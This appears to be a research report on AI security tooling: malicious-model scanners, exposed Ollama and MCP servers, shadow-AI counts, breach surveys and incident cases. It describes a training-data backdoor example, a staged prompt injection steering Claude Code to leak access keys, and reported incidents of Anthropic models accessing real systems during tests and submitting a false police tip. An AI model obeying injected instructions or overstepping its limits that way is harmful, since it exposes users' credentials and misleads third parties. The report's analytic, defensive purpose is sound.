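Fickling's results depend heavily on how the researchers ran it. Digregorio and colleagues used its protection during loading, which stopped every malicious file. Ali and Case used its file analysis, which flagged every harmless file and missed nearly every malicious one. They report that it could not read PyTorch's archives and crashed on some instructions. A working scanner seems unlikely to fail in both directions, so their result probably reflects the set-up more than Fickling's rules.

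In the tests by Qin and colleagues, their own scanner, DITTO, caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless models. A language model makes DITTO's final decision. When GPT-4.1-nano replaced the default language model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that do no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no errors. A company would therefore have to test such a scanner again whenever the vendor changed the language model.

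All four groups that used the PickleBall files were testing their own tool. The RE-MOAT researchers, like Ali and Case, used files that someone else had collected, but they chose how to install and configure the rival tools. A neutral laboratory could ask each developer to approve the settings, then test the tools on malicious files that no developer had seen.

### What file scanners do not look for

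The PickleBall set contains only pickle-based models, so ModelShield's error rates on it apply to just one family of the 36 file formats the tool supports. Digregorio and colleagues also tested RE-MOAT on 31 demonstration attacks against three machine-learning libraries, including attacks in other formats, and it caught all of them. The researchers had written or adapted most of these attacks themselves, with the same four goals in mind, so the attacks are less varied than one might expect from a set of 31.

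None of these tests covers backdoors, which are hidden responses that an attacker may be able to train into a model by altering its training data. For example, someone could add fake emails to the retailer's training data so that its assistant approves any refund request containing a certain phrase. The resulting model file would contain ordinary weights and no malicious code. Kellas and colleagues exclude altered weights from the attacks that PickleBall is meant to stop, and Digregorio and colleagues exclude attacks on a model's predictions.

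Running the model in isolation doesn't solve this problem. A model calculates its answers by multiplying large tables of numbers, which involves no system calls, so a scanner that monitors the operating system can't distinguish approving a fraudulent refund from refusing one. Converting the file to safetensors wouldn't help either, because the conversion keeps the weights. The retailer would have to test the assistant's answers or check who could change its training data.

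## Measurements of public model repositories and exposed AI services

A quarter of the models in the PickleBall test set are labelled malicious, far more than a company would meet in practice. To see how common such models are on public sites, Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on Alibaba's ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle, a site for data scientists. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those scanned there.

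### Most of the malicious models look like demonstrations

Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One is the model mentioned earlier that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded it. The other was disguised as a small add-on for adjusting an existing model. When loaded, it collected the computer's list of user accounts and its environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, and sent them to outside addresses.

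Many of the others appear to be researchers' demonstrations. The names of 31 of the 41 include "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept), as in `modelscan-bypass-timeit`. Four accounts uploaded 22 of the models. No downloads were recorded for 35 of the 41, and the most downloaded, with 192, was a self-described proof of concept. Names are only a rough guide, since an attacker could also call a file a test. A demonstration can also still run unwanted code.

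If we count only the two confirmed pieces of malware, the rate on Hugging Face falls to one in 52,500. Ali and Case kept scanning the site until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among a further 224,164, again including two pieces of real malware. One of those had 126 downloads by the time ModelShield flagged it, within an hour of its upload. Automated programs, including scanners, also download models, so it may have had fewer than 126 victims.

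Other scans have produced different rates. Casey and colleagues found 14 malicious models among 12,973, or about one in 930. MalHug, an earlier scanner that Ali and Case cite, found 91 among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The scans used different detection methods and covered different models, so they don't show whether malicious models are becoming more common. The rates also count each model once, however many people use it. A company that downloads only popular models from established publishers probably faces a lower rate than any of these.

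### What other scanners caught

Ali and Case also ran four static scanners on the 41 models. ModelScan caught 12 (29%), PickleScan 23 (56%), Fickling 33 (80%) and ModelAudit 38 (93%). ModelAudit stopped responding on the three it missed, so a company that blocked every file its scanner couldn't finish scanning would have blocked those too.

ModelScan and PickleScan scored low partly because many of the publishers were trying to get past these scanners, an aim reflected in their models' names. ModelScan's 29% is therefore a poor estimate of how much ordinary malware it would catch. When ModelShield examined the 41 models, Hugging Face's own scanning had fully flagged only six and had flagged some of the files in a seventh.

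ModelShield's detection rate on these models is 100% because the list includes only models it found. To look for malicious models it had missed, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the models and inspected the 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading software before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further.

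ModelShield detected five of the eight malicious models, which suggests that it misses a substantial share, but the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 24% to 91%. The check also excludes any malicious model that every scanner missed.

### False alarms across Hugging Face

Suppose a scanner catches 93% of the malicious models on Hugging Face, as ModelAudit did, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The 1% is an assumption, and a generous one for ModelAudit, which flagged 36% of the harmless models in the PickleBall set. If the 41 were the only malicious models among the 105,000, the scanner would produce

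$$41 \times 0.93 \approx 38 \text{ real alarms} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 104{,}959 \times 0.01 \approx 1{,}050 \text{ false ones}$$

Under 4% of the alarms would be real. At most two of the nearly 1,100 would concern confirmed real-world malware.

Catching more malicious models would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. A scanner that caught all 41 would still raise 1,050 false alarms, so the share would stay below 4%. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 27%.

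In the check on 10,000 models, the static scanners flagged 565, of which 557 were harmless. Only 1.4% of the alarms were real, a worse measured result than the calculated figure. Using several scanners together made this worse, because each one added its own false alarms.

These numbers are a bigger problem for Hugging Face than for one company. Suppose the retailer loads 200 new models a year, picked at random from the site. A 1% false positive rate would produce about two false alarms a year, which somebody could easily investigate. The retailer would encounter a malicious model like the 41 about once every 13 years, and real malware about once every 260 years. The scan could still be worthwhile, since one such file could give an attacker control of a data scientist's computer, but the retailer would need many years of records to see any effect on its incidents.

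Malicious models can also stay online after they are found. Hugging Face removed the remote-control model within two days of Ali and Case's report, but 29 of the 41 models were still online in September 2026. These included the model that collected account names and environment variables, even though Hugging Face's scanner had flagged it.

### What public documentation leaves out

Even when a model is harmless, a company also needs to know what it contains and where it came from. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) examined how much of an AIBOM a program can fill in from public information in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. They collected records of 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. The results therefore describe models that people use, and little-used ones may be less well documented.

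The researchers ran OWASP's free AIBOM generator on each model. The generator also scores each AIBOM out of 100, based on the share of fields it could fill, and deducts points when important ones are missing. The average score was 54, and every score fell between 47 and 69.

| Category | Maximum points | Average share filled | Examples of fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the format | 20 | 100% | Format version, serial number |
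| Basic facts | 20 | 82% | Model name, version, licence |
| Links | 10 | 68% | Download page, source code, research paper |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | Purpose, supplier, compliance with standards |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | Training data, limitations, safety risks |

The average score overstates how well the models are documented. The required fields mostly describe the AIBOM itself, so every model gets those 20 points however little its publisher wrote. Nearly every AIBOM also had a model description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

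Licences appeared in 73% of the AIBOMs and datasets in 39%. Only 17% listed technical limitations, 10% included a safety risk assessment, and 19 of 97,940 reported energy consumption.

Seven model card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were blank in every AIBOM. At least one of these publishers probably wrote something about intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

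Gaps in an inventory built this way matter most when something goes wrong. Suppose researchers discover that somebody tampered with a public dataset, and the retailer searches its AIBOMs for models trained on it. If its models resemble those in the study, about 61% list no dataset, so the search would miss them whether or not they used the data. The retailer could not assume those models were safe and would have to ask their suppliers.

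It could also prefer models with better documentation. Among models with both a research paper and a declared dataset, 49% listed technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither.

### Counts of exposed model servers

Public repositories show what companies might download. To find AI already in use, researchers scan the internet for servers that respond to requests from anyone. Many of these scans count servers running Ollama, a free program for running models on one's own computer. According to *Silent Brothers*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, Ollama accepts requests only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

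Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected devices and services. On 20 April 2025, they found 320,102 public services running 15 kinds of software, including 155,423 copies of Ollama. They identified the services mainly by features such as page titles and port numbers, and contacted only samples of them. The total also includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for many kinds of work besides AI.

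SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys jointly found 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days (The Hacker News, January 2026). This total includes every host seen during that period, so it doesn't show how many were online at one time. The researchers saw 36% of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76% of all sightings.

Other totals differ even more. In May, ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) repeated the security company Cyera's estimate of more than 300,000 instances. Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted 10,600, but included only "high-confidence" cases. Because the methods differ so much, these totals can't show how fast exposure is growing.

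These measurements don't show how many companies are exposed. By one classification, 56% of the hosts in the SentinelLABS study were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Many of these hosts may belong to hobbyists, whose machines company security tools wouldn't cover.

### Counts of exposed MCP servers

Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers can be riskier to expose because they let a caller act on other systems. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (December 2025) reported that Bitsight, a risk management company, had found roughly 1,000 servers with no authorisation controls. *Update on Exposed MCP Servers*, by Oliveira and Fiser, reports that Trend Micro's count of exposed servers almost tripled after its earlier report.

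Three larger studies followed in 2026: Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*; Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*; and Padilla's *Exposed by Design*. All three confirmed candidate servers by starting an MCP session and checking the reply.

| | Censys | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Censys's own internet scans | Two search engines for connected devices | Eleven sources, including code sites and MCP directories |
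| Confirmed | 12,520 services on 28 April | 7,973 servers, from 28,715 candidates | 640 servers over four scans in July |
| Tools open without a login | No share given | 40.6% | 23% (106 of 464, in one scan) |

Censys counted 12,520 MCP servers after only four days of scanning for them, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Most of that increase probably came from its new scanner finding servers that already existed. Padilla's total is smaller partly because many servers did not appear in the sources he searched.

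Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the 414 servers he tested lacked OAuth, a standard sign-in method. A server without OAuth can still require a key or password, so the 23% in the table is the better measure of open access, though it comes from a single scan.

An open server isn't necessarily dangerous. Censys classified 687 services as offering control of a computer, based on their tools' names and without running the tools. About 90 services had tools with names such as `run_command`. One server that advertised access keys for a production database was probably a honeypot, a decoy for attracting attackers.

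Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at a random selection of open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one belonged to a company that had meant it for internal use. Anyone who connected to it could search more than 5,000 records, including customers' names, phone numbers and home or office addresses.

Automated scanners don't reliably separate risky MCP servers from safe ones. Chen, An and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking MCP Security*, assembled 64,611 distinct MCP servers from public code and studied the scanners that check them. The scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky, but when the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct. A company relying on these ratings would have a finding for almost every server and little help in choosing which to fix.

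### Whether owners fixed the problem

None of these projects has published the share of owners who fixed an exposure after being told about it. Padilla comes closest. He filed reports on 68 vulnerabilities, of which 19 are public and 49 were still confidential when he wrote, to give the developers time to fix them. Some developers fixed the problem within a day, others didn't answer for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running. Developers fixed all three flaws he describes in detail, but he may have chosen those because they had been fixed.

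A server's disappearance is weak evidence that it was fixed. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla attributes most of this to temporary hosting, automated tests and laptops going offline, and notes that the same vulnerable code can return at a new address. Only nine (22%) of the 41 servers with the most severe ratings had disappeared.

Owners don't always install available fixes. The OECD's *Critical RCE Flaw in Ollama AI Platform* (2024) reported that more than 1,000 exposed copies of Ollama still lacked the fix for a flaw that let attackers run their own code. Outside researchers often can't warn the owners, because an internet address may not reveal who they are. SentinelLABS could not classify the type of network for 19% of its results. A company scanning its own systems can contact owners more easily if its inventory lists one for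 each server.

### How often exposure leads to harm

Attackers look for exposed AI services. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, published an analysis of 14 days of logs from a small web server. Somebody had been searching it for MCP servers, AI assistants' settings files and model endpoints, although it had none. TechRadar's *Over 175,000 publicly exposed Ollama AI servers discovered worldwide* reports that attackers use some open Ollama servers to write spam and malware.

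Neither report shows how often an exposed server causes its owner serious harm. To measure that, researchers would have to follow a known group of exposed servers and record which ones attackers used and what the owners lost. The losses would vary widely. Someone who hijacks a hobbyist's Ollama server may use up only the owner's electricity and computing time, while an open customer database could lead to a large data breach.

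Even the customer database that Zhou and colleagues found is evidence only of an exposure. They describe what an outsider could have read and reported the problem to the affected party, but they don't describe anyone taking data.

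## Vendor counts and surveys of companies

Internet scans find only the AI systems that respond to outsiders. Security software vendors can find more, because customers install their software on employees' computers and connect it to private code. Their counts are some of the best public evidence of how much AI use goes unrecorded at companies, but the vendors profit when the numbers are alarming.

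The largest gap between found and approved agents comes from CrowdStrike, a security company whose software monitors employees' computers. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports that one customer, among the 500 largest companies in the United States, had approved 300 AI agents but found 18,000 when it turned on CrowdStrike's agent discovery in August. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, opened the launch of a new product, Falcon Guardian, with these figures.

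### What 18,000 agents could mean

The other 17,700 agents were not necessarily shadow AI, and CrowdStrike would not disclose how many were. The 18,000 included the common programming tools Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Kiro. If the customer's list recorded individual agents, but managers had let whole departments use Claude Code, thousands of the unlisted agents may have had permission.

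The total also depends on the counting rule. Microsoft counts each type of agent once per user and device, so 6,000 developers with three coding tools each would count as 18,000 agents. That is very different from having 18,000 separate automated programs, each with its own access to company data.

Counts of agents also depend on how an agent is defined. Canale and Soulis consider software an agent only if it acts on the model's output. A code editor qualifies when it fixes a bug and runs the tests, but not when it only suggests the next line. A sensor that identifies the editor by name would count it as an agent in both cases.

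CrowdStrike also told investors that there are roughly 90 agents per employee, a figure it attributed to outside research it did not identify. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, but companies of this customer's rank usually have many times more. The two figures probably count different things, or at least one of them is far from typical.

CrowdStrike also chose this customer as an example for a product launch, so other customers may have found much smaller gaps. The count is good evidence that a large company's approval list can omit most of its agents. It doesn't show how common such gaps are, or whether any of the unlisted agents caused harm.

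CrowdStrike also used its launch to show how an inventory could help after an attack. In an attack it staged to demonstrate its own software, Claude Code followed a link to a page with hidden instructions to load a "skill" (a reusable file of instructions for agents) and send out the engineer's access keys. The software blocked the attempt, and a search then found 12 agents that had used the same skill, which a company could check first.

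### MCP servers on developers' computers

Canale and Soulis cite a broader count, covering nearly 10,000 developer environments, as evidence that agents have spread beyond companies' inventories. They write that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server, and that such servers were found "installed on developer machines outside the centralized inventory".

The source is *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) by Snyk, which sells tools for securing code. Snyk made the weaker claim that MCP servers "may be installed" outside the inventory, and its article does not give the number of servers missing from companies' records. The 50.8% therefore shows how common MCP servers are among these developers, but not how many of the servers lacked approval.

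Snyk also reports that 43% of the developers ran at least two AI coding tools and 37% ran at least three. Among the developers with MCP servers, one in seven had at least one security finding, and one in 12 had a finding rated high or critical. These groups make up about 7% and 4% of all the developers.

How often a scan finds a problem depends heavily on the scanner. The scanners that Chen and colleagues studied flagged almost every public MCP server. Snyk counted developers, not servers, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the difference is so large that the scanners must use different rules for what counts as a problem. Snyk also lists 392 "confirmed" cases of tool poisoning, but even if all are genuine, they do not show that any agent followed the hidden instructions.

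It is also unclear whom the sample represents. Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* describes the data as anonymised telemetry, meaning that software recorded what was on the machines, but also refers to developers "we surveyed". Some of the environments belonged to early adopters of Snyk's product for securing AI coding, who probably use more AI coding tools than average. Snyk then used the same figures when it launched the product.

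*Agentic Much?* (Robbes and colleagues, 2026), cited by Canale and Soulis, estimates that 22.2% to 28.7% of 128,018 GitHub projects use coding agents. This supports the general point that such agents are common, but the study covers projects, not companies, so it doesn't measure how many agents an employer has failed to record.

### The claim that companies see a third of their AI

In August, Snyk made the stronger claim that most security programmes detect only about a third of their organisation's AI (*Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface*, 2026). Canale and Soulis also repeat this claim.

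Snyk based this on scans of about 1.39 million code repositories belonging to more than 3,000 customers. It counted models, agent frameworks, MCP servers, datasets and other components, and found about three times as many components as models. Snyk then assumed that security teams could see only the models.

The calculation doesn't measure what security teams knew. Suppose the retailer's code contains one model, one dataset and one MCP server, and its security team has a record of all three. By Snyk's method, the team still sees only a third of the retailer's AI. Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026) more accurately describes the AI that Snyk detected as about three times as large as an inventory of models alone would indicate.

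By Snyk's figures, the share of organisations running both agent frameworks and MCP servers rose by about 64% between January and August, though Snyk states that it "has nearly doubled" in six months. In January, 28% of organisations used at least one of the two, and 36% of those used both, which is 10% of the total. By August, the figures were 33% and 50%, or 16.5% of the total. The January sample was much smaller, at just over 500 organisations, so some of the change may come from studying different customers.

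Employee surveys provide evidence of unapproved AI use without relying on a scanner. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,000 people, in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. Some of these violations may not involve shadow AI, since an employee can also break policy by pasting confidential text into an approved chatbot. Still, the survey suggests that a company can't build a complete inventory by asking its staff.

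A company with a complete inventory may still not restrict what its agents can do. Columbus cites a July VentureBeat survey in which only 18% of 116 companies isolated their highest-risk agents.

### IBM and Ponemon's studies of breached companies

The counts of agents and servers do not include incidents. The most widely quoted source on incidents is an annual study by the Ponemon Institute, a research organisation. IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes the study. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that IBM also sells the kinds of security products that the findings favour.

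IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Ponemon conducted 3,470 interviews with people who knew about the breaches, including executives and security staff. The 2026 edition, which IBM (2026) announced on 29 July, covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 and draws on 3,558 interviews.

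| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Share of those that lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Shadow AI incidents | 20% | 43% |
| Organisations with an AI governance policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

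The share of organisations reporting an AI breach rose from 13% to 21%, or from about 78 organisations to 126. Ponemon studies different organisations each year, so this doesn't show that AI breaches became more common at any particular company. In 2025, another 8% of organisations did not know whether they had suffered one, so better detection could account for part of the increase.

Ponemon did not select the organisations at random, and the 2025 report says that readers can't calculate margins of error from the results. The researchers believe their sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes. Both editions leave out very small and very large breaches, and the largest in the 2025 study exposed about 114,000 records.

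The 2026 study gives a rough idea of how many AI breaches involved weaknesses that AI-SPM tools look for. About 34 of the 602 organisations in the study, or 27% of those with an AI breach, reported a cloud misconfiguration affecting their AI. An equal share reported a compromised application, plug-in or programming interface. The results do not show whether a scan would have found these problems before the attackers did.

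In 2025, 24% of organisations with an AI incident reported *model inversion* as a cause, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying a model. These queries can look like ordinary use, so it is surprising that so many organisations recognised the attack. Some respondents may have guessed or interpreted the term loosely.

### What shadow AI adds to the cost

IBM (2025) promoted a figure of $670,000 for the extra breach cost associated with shadow AI. This is the difference between the average cost of a breach at organisations that used a lot of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and at those that used little or none ($4.07 million), whether or not the breach involved shadow AI. Breaches that involved shadow AI cost about $200,000 more than the overall average in 2025, and $400,000 more in 2026.

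Neither comparison shows that shadow AI made breaches more expensive, because large companies probably have both more unapproved tools and costlier breaches, and IBM examined each factor separately. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, against $4.70 million for other incidents, but this comparison has the same problem.

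### What the 43% is a share of

Press accounts describe the 2026 shadow AI figure of 43% in at least three ways. ComplexDiscovery describes it as a share of the sample, Cybersecurity Dive (2026) as a share of security incidents, and Callahan (2026), in *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches*, as a share of all security breaches.

For the 2025 report, Ponemon asked, "Has your organization experienced a security incident involving shadow AI?" Of the organisations, 20% answered yes, 69% no and 11% were unsure. IBM's text beside the chart nevertheless describes the 20% as a share of breaches, which may explain some of the later confusion. All the accounts compare the 43% with that 20%, so the 43% is most likely also a share of organisations, meaning that about 259 of the 602 answered yes.

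The difference matters because one organisation can have many incidents. If the retailer had 50 security incidents in a year and one involved shadow AI, it would answer yes. If every organisation were like that, 100% would report a shadow AI incident, but only 2% of incidents would involve shadow AI.

The 43% also doesn't apply to companies in general, because every organisation in the sample had suffered a data breach. It doesn't show that shadow AI caused the incidents either, because the 2025 question was only whether an incident *involved* it.

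### Why "92% lacked access controls" needs a comparison

The 2026 finding that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked proper AI access controls does not by itself show that missing controls lead to breaches. If 92% of organisations without an AI breach also lacked them, there would be no connection between missing controls and breaches in the data.

IBM does not publish the share for organisations without an AI breach, but it can be estimated from other figures. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that roughly 20% of organisations had an AI breach, that 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, and that 40% of all organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. In a group of 1,000 organisations, those percentages would give:

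| | AI breach | No AI breach | Total | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without access controls | 184 | 416 | 600 | 31% |
| With access controls | 16 | 384 | 400 | 4% |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 20% |

The 184 is 92% of the 200 organisations with an AI breach. Subtracting it from the 600 without controls leaves 416, so 52% of the organisations without an AI breach lacked controls, compared with 92% of those with one. In symbols, where $B$ is an AI breach and $C$ is having access controls:

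$$P(B \mid \text{no } C) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.92}{0.60} \approx 31\% \qquad P(B \mid C) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.08}{0.40} = 4\%$$

On these figures, organisations without access controls would be almost eight times as likely to have had an AI breach as those with them, but only if the questions about access controls match and cover the same organisations. The published wording suggests that the questions may not match. *Policy without control* (Emerging Europe, 2026), a later version of ComplexDiscovery's article, says that the 92% lacked *proper* access controls, which include role-based access and multifactor authentication. The 40% used access controls of some kind. An organisation with a weak password system could belong to both groups.

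If the standard for "proper" controls is higher, fewer than 40% of organisations meet it, and the difference in risk shrinks. If only 15% had proper controls, 22% of organisations without them would have had an AI breach, compared with 11% of those with them. If only 8% had proper controls, both shares would be 20%, and there would be no link between controls and breaches.

Organisations that use no AI could bias the result in the other direction. They can't have an AI breach and have no reason to control access to AI, so including them makes the group without controls look safer. If 100 of the 416 organisations that had neither controls nor an AI breach used no AI, removing them would raise the risk of an AI breach in the group without controls from 31% to 37%.

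### Problems that matching questions would not solve

Even if the questions matched, organisations would still be describing themselves after a breach. An organisation whose AI system was breached has an obvious reason to conclude that its controls were inadequate, while one with identical controls and no AI breach may still believe that its controls are fine.

Studying only breached organisations can also create a difference where none exists. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 companies have AI access controls and 1,000 do not. Each group has ten AI breaches, so the controls make no difference. But the companies with controls also have better monitoring, and they detect 90 ordinary breaches while the others detect 40. If no company has more than one breach, a study of breached companies would find AI breaches at 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, and the controls would appear to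 halve the risk.

Access controls may also be a sign of a well-run security department. Companies that restrict access to their AI may train their staff better and install software updates faster, and the published percentages can't separate these effects.

If access controls do reduce AI breaches, companies could prevent some incidents by adding controls where a scan finds them missing. But that would not show that scanning leads companies to add them. Companies can require a login for every AI system without an AI-SPM tool, and companies that have one may not fix the problems it finds.

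### What the studies measured instead of scanning

Neither edition appears to measure directly whether organisations keep an inventory of their AI or scan it continuously. The closest item is whether they regularly audit for unsanctioned AI. In 2025, 34% of organisations with an AI governance policy did so, or about 13% of the whole sample. The 2026 figure is 29%. ComplexDiscovery treats this as a share of all breached organisations, but *Shadow AI Data Breach Cost 2026* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026) describes another control from the same list as a share of those enforcing AI governance. If the 29% is a share of organisations with a governance policy, as in 2025, only about 9% of the sample ran such audits.

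An audit also doesn't require a scanner. A finance manager who searches expense claims for AI subscriptions once a year could reasonably answer yes.

In the 2026 study, IBM also reports that only 18% of organisations used AI agents for vulnerability scanning and management. This figure does not measure how many organisations scanned their AI, because the agents could have been looking for weaknesses in any of their systems.

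Some of the factors IBM compared with breach costs relate to posture management. In 2025, costs were about $192,000 below average at organisations with AI governance technology, and about $161,000 below average at those with attack surface management tools, which look for systems that outsiders can reach. In 2026, costs were about $201,000 above average at organisations with poor visibility into which applications they had, AI or otherwise.

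These figures measure the cost of breaches that have already happened. If an AI-SPM tool halved the number of breaches but left the average cost unchanged, this kind of comparison would show no benefit. To measure prevention, researchers would need to follow companies that scan their AI and companies that don't, including those that never have a breach. Insurers come closer to having such data, because their records include customers who never make a claim.

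## Case reports of AI incidents

Surveys count incidents without showing how each one happened. Case reports give more detail, so they allow a rough test of whether an AI-SPM tool could have helped. The test has four questions, which follow the steps from a scan to a prevented incident:

1. Did the owner know about the asset?
2. Could a scanner have seen the weakness beforehand?
3. Was there time to fix it?
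4. Would the fix have stopped the harm?

Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 have causes different enough to make the comparison useful.

### An open database and open computing clusters

In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek was in the news for its R1 model, researchers at Wiz examined its systems from outside. They found about 30 internet addresses, most of which looked harmless, then checked them for less common points of entry. Within minutes they found a database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, including secret keys and users' chats. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz published the discovery on 29 January, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days later.

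Ray is an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a group of computers, called a cluster. If a company leaves a cluster's control page open to the internet without a login, anyone can run programs on the whole cluster. In early November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz found attackers doing this on a large scale (*ShadowRay 2.0*, 2025). The attackers used each captured cluster to find and capture others. They also used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, according to BeyondMachines, a security news site.

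ShadowRay 2.0 was the second wave of attacks on Ray servers. *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters* (Underhill, 2025) dates the first wave to March 2024 and reports that more than 230,000 Ray servers are now exposed to the internet. That count comes from Oligo Security, where Lumelsky and Elbaz work, and it doesn't show how many of the servers attackers took over.

### Stolen access tokens

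Drift is an AI chat agent that Salesloft sells to marketing teams. Customers connected it to other services, such as Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program access another without a password.

Salesloft confirmed that intruders were inside its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. The intruders used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts, mostly between 8 and 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected (The Hacker News, 2025). *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (SecurityWeek, 2025) reported that the thieves were especially interested in other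 keys that customers had stored in their records, such as those for Amazon's cloud.

On 26 August, Google researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, which initially described a problem with Drift's Salesforce connection. Two days later, they widened the warning and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens connected to Drift as compromised.

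### Two software packages that turned malicious

The postmark-mcp package was an MCP server that let agents send email through the Postmark service. Postmark had an official version on GitHub, but somebody else copied the code and published it under the same name on npm, according to ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails*. The publisher first released 15 harmless versions (SC Media). Version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the publisher. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* dates that version to 17 September 2025.

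LiteLLM is a popular Python package that lets a program use models from many providers. On 24 March 2026, attackers with a stolen publishing key released two malicious versions of it, the first at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later (Integrity360). Both versions searched the computers they ran on for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 because a mistake in the malicious code had crashed their machine. The package library that hosts LiteLLM removed access to it within a few hours (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

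### Two incidents in Anthropic's own tests

Anthropic tests how well its models can attack computer systems, in environments that are supposed to have no internet access. In July 2026, the company disclosed that some models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during these tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

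The second incident happened in a different kind of test, in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip through the page's form. Its instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026)).

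Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip among the site's spam and that nobody had investigated it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police in October. The police criticised the company for the delay (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026).

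### Answers to the four questions

In the table, the owner for Drift is a customer that lost data, because the customer is the one who would have scanned the connection. The owner for the two packages is a company that installed them.

| Case | Did the owner know about the asset? | Could a scanner have seen the weakness? | Was there time to fix it? | Would the fix have stopped the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
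| DeepSeek's database | Not published | Yes, no password | Unclear, at most about three weeks of logs | Yes, if anyone besides Wiz got in |
| Ray clusters | Not published | Yes, no login | Yes, 20 months after the first attacks | Yes |
| Drift tokens | Probably, in most cases | Broad access, yes; the theft, no | To narrow access, yes; after the public warning, no | In part |
| postmark-mcp | Often not, according to its finder | Unofficial publisher, yes; malicious line, not before 17 September | To switch to the official version, yes; to react to the new line, hardly | Yes |
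| LiteLLM | Varied | Automatic updates, yes; malicious code, not before release | To lock the version, yes; to react to the release, about an hour | Yes |
| Anthropic's connected test environment | Yes | Probably, an open internet connection | Not published | Yes |
| False police tip | Yes | In part, permission to submit forms | Not published | Yes, but only by limiting the test |

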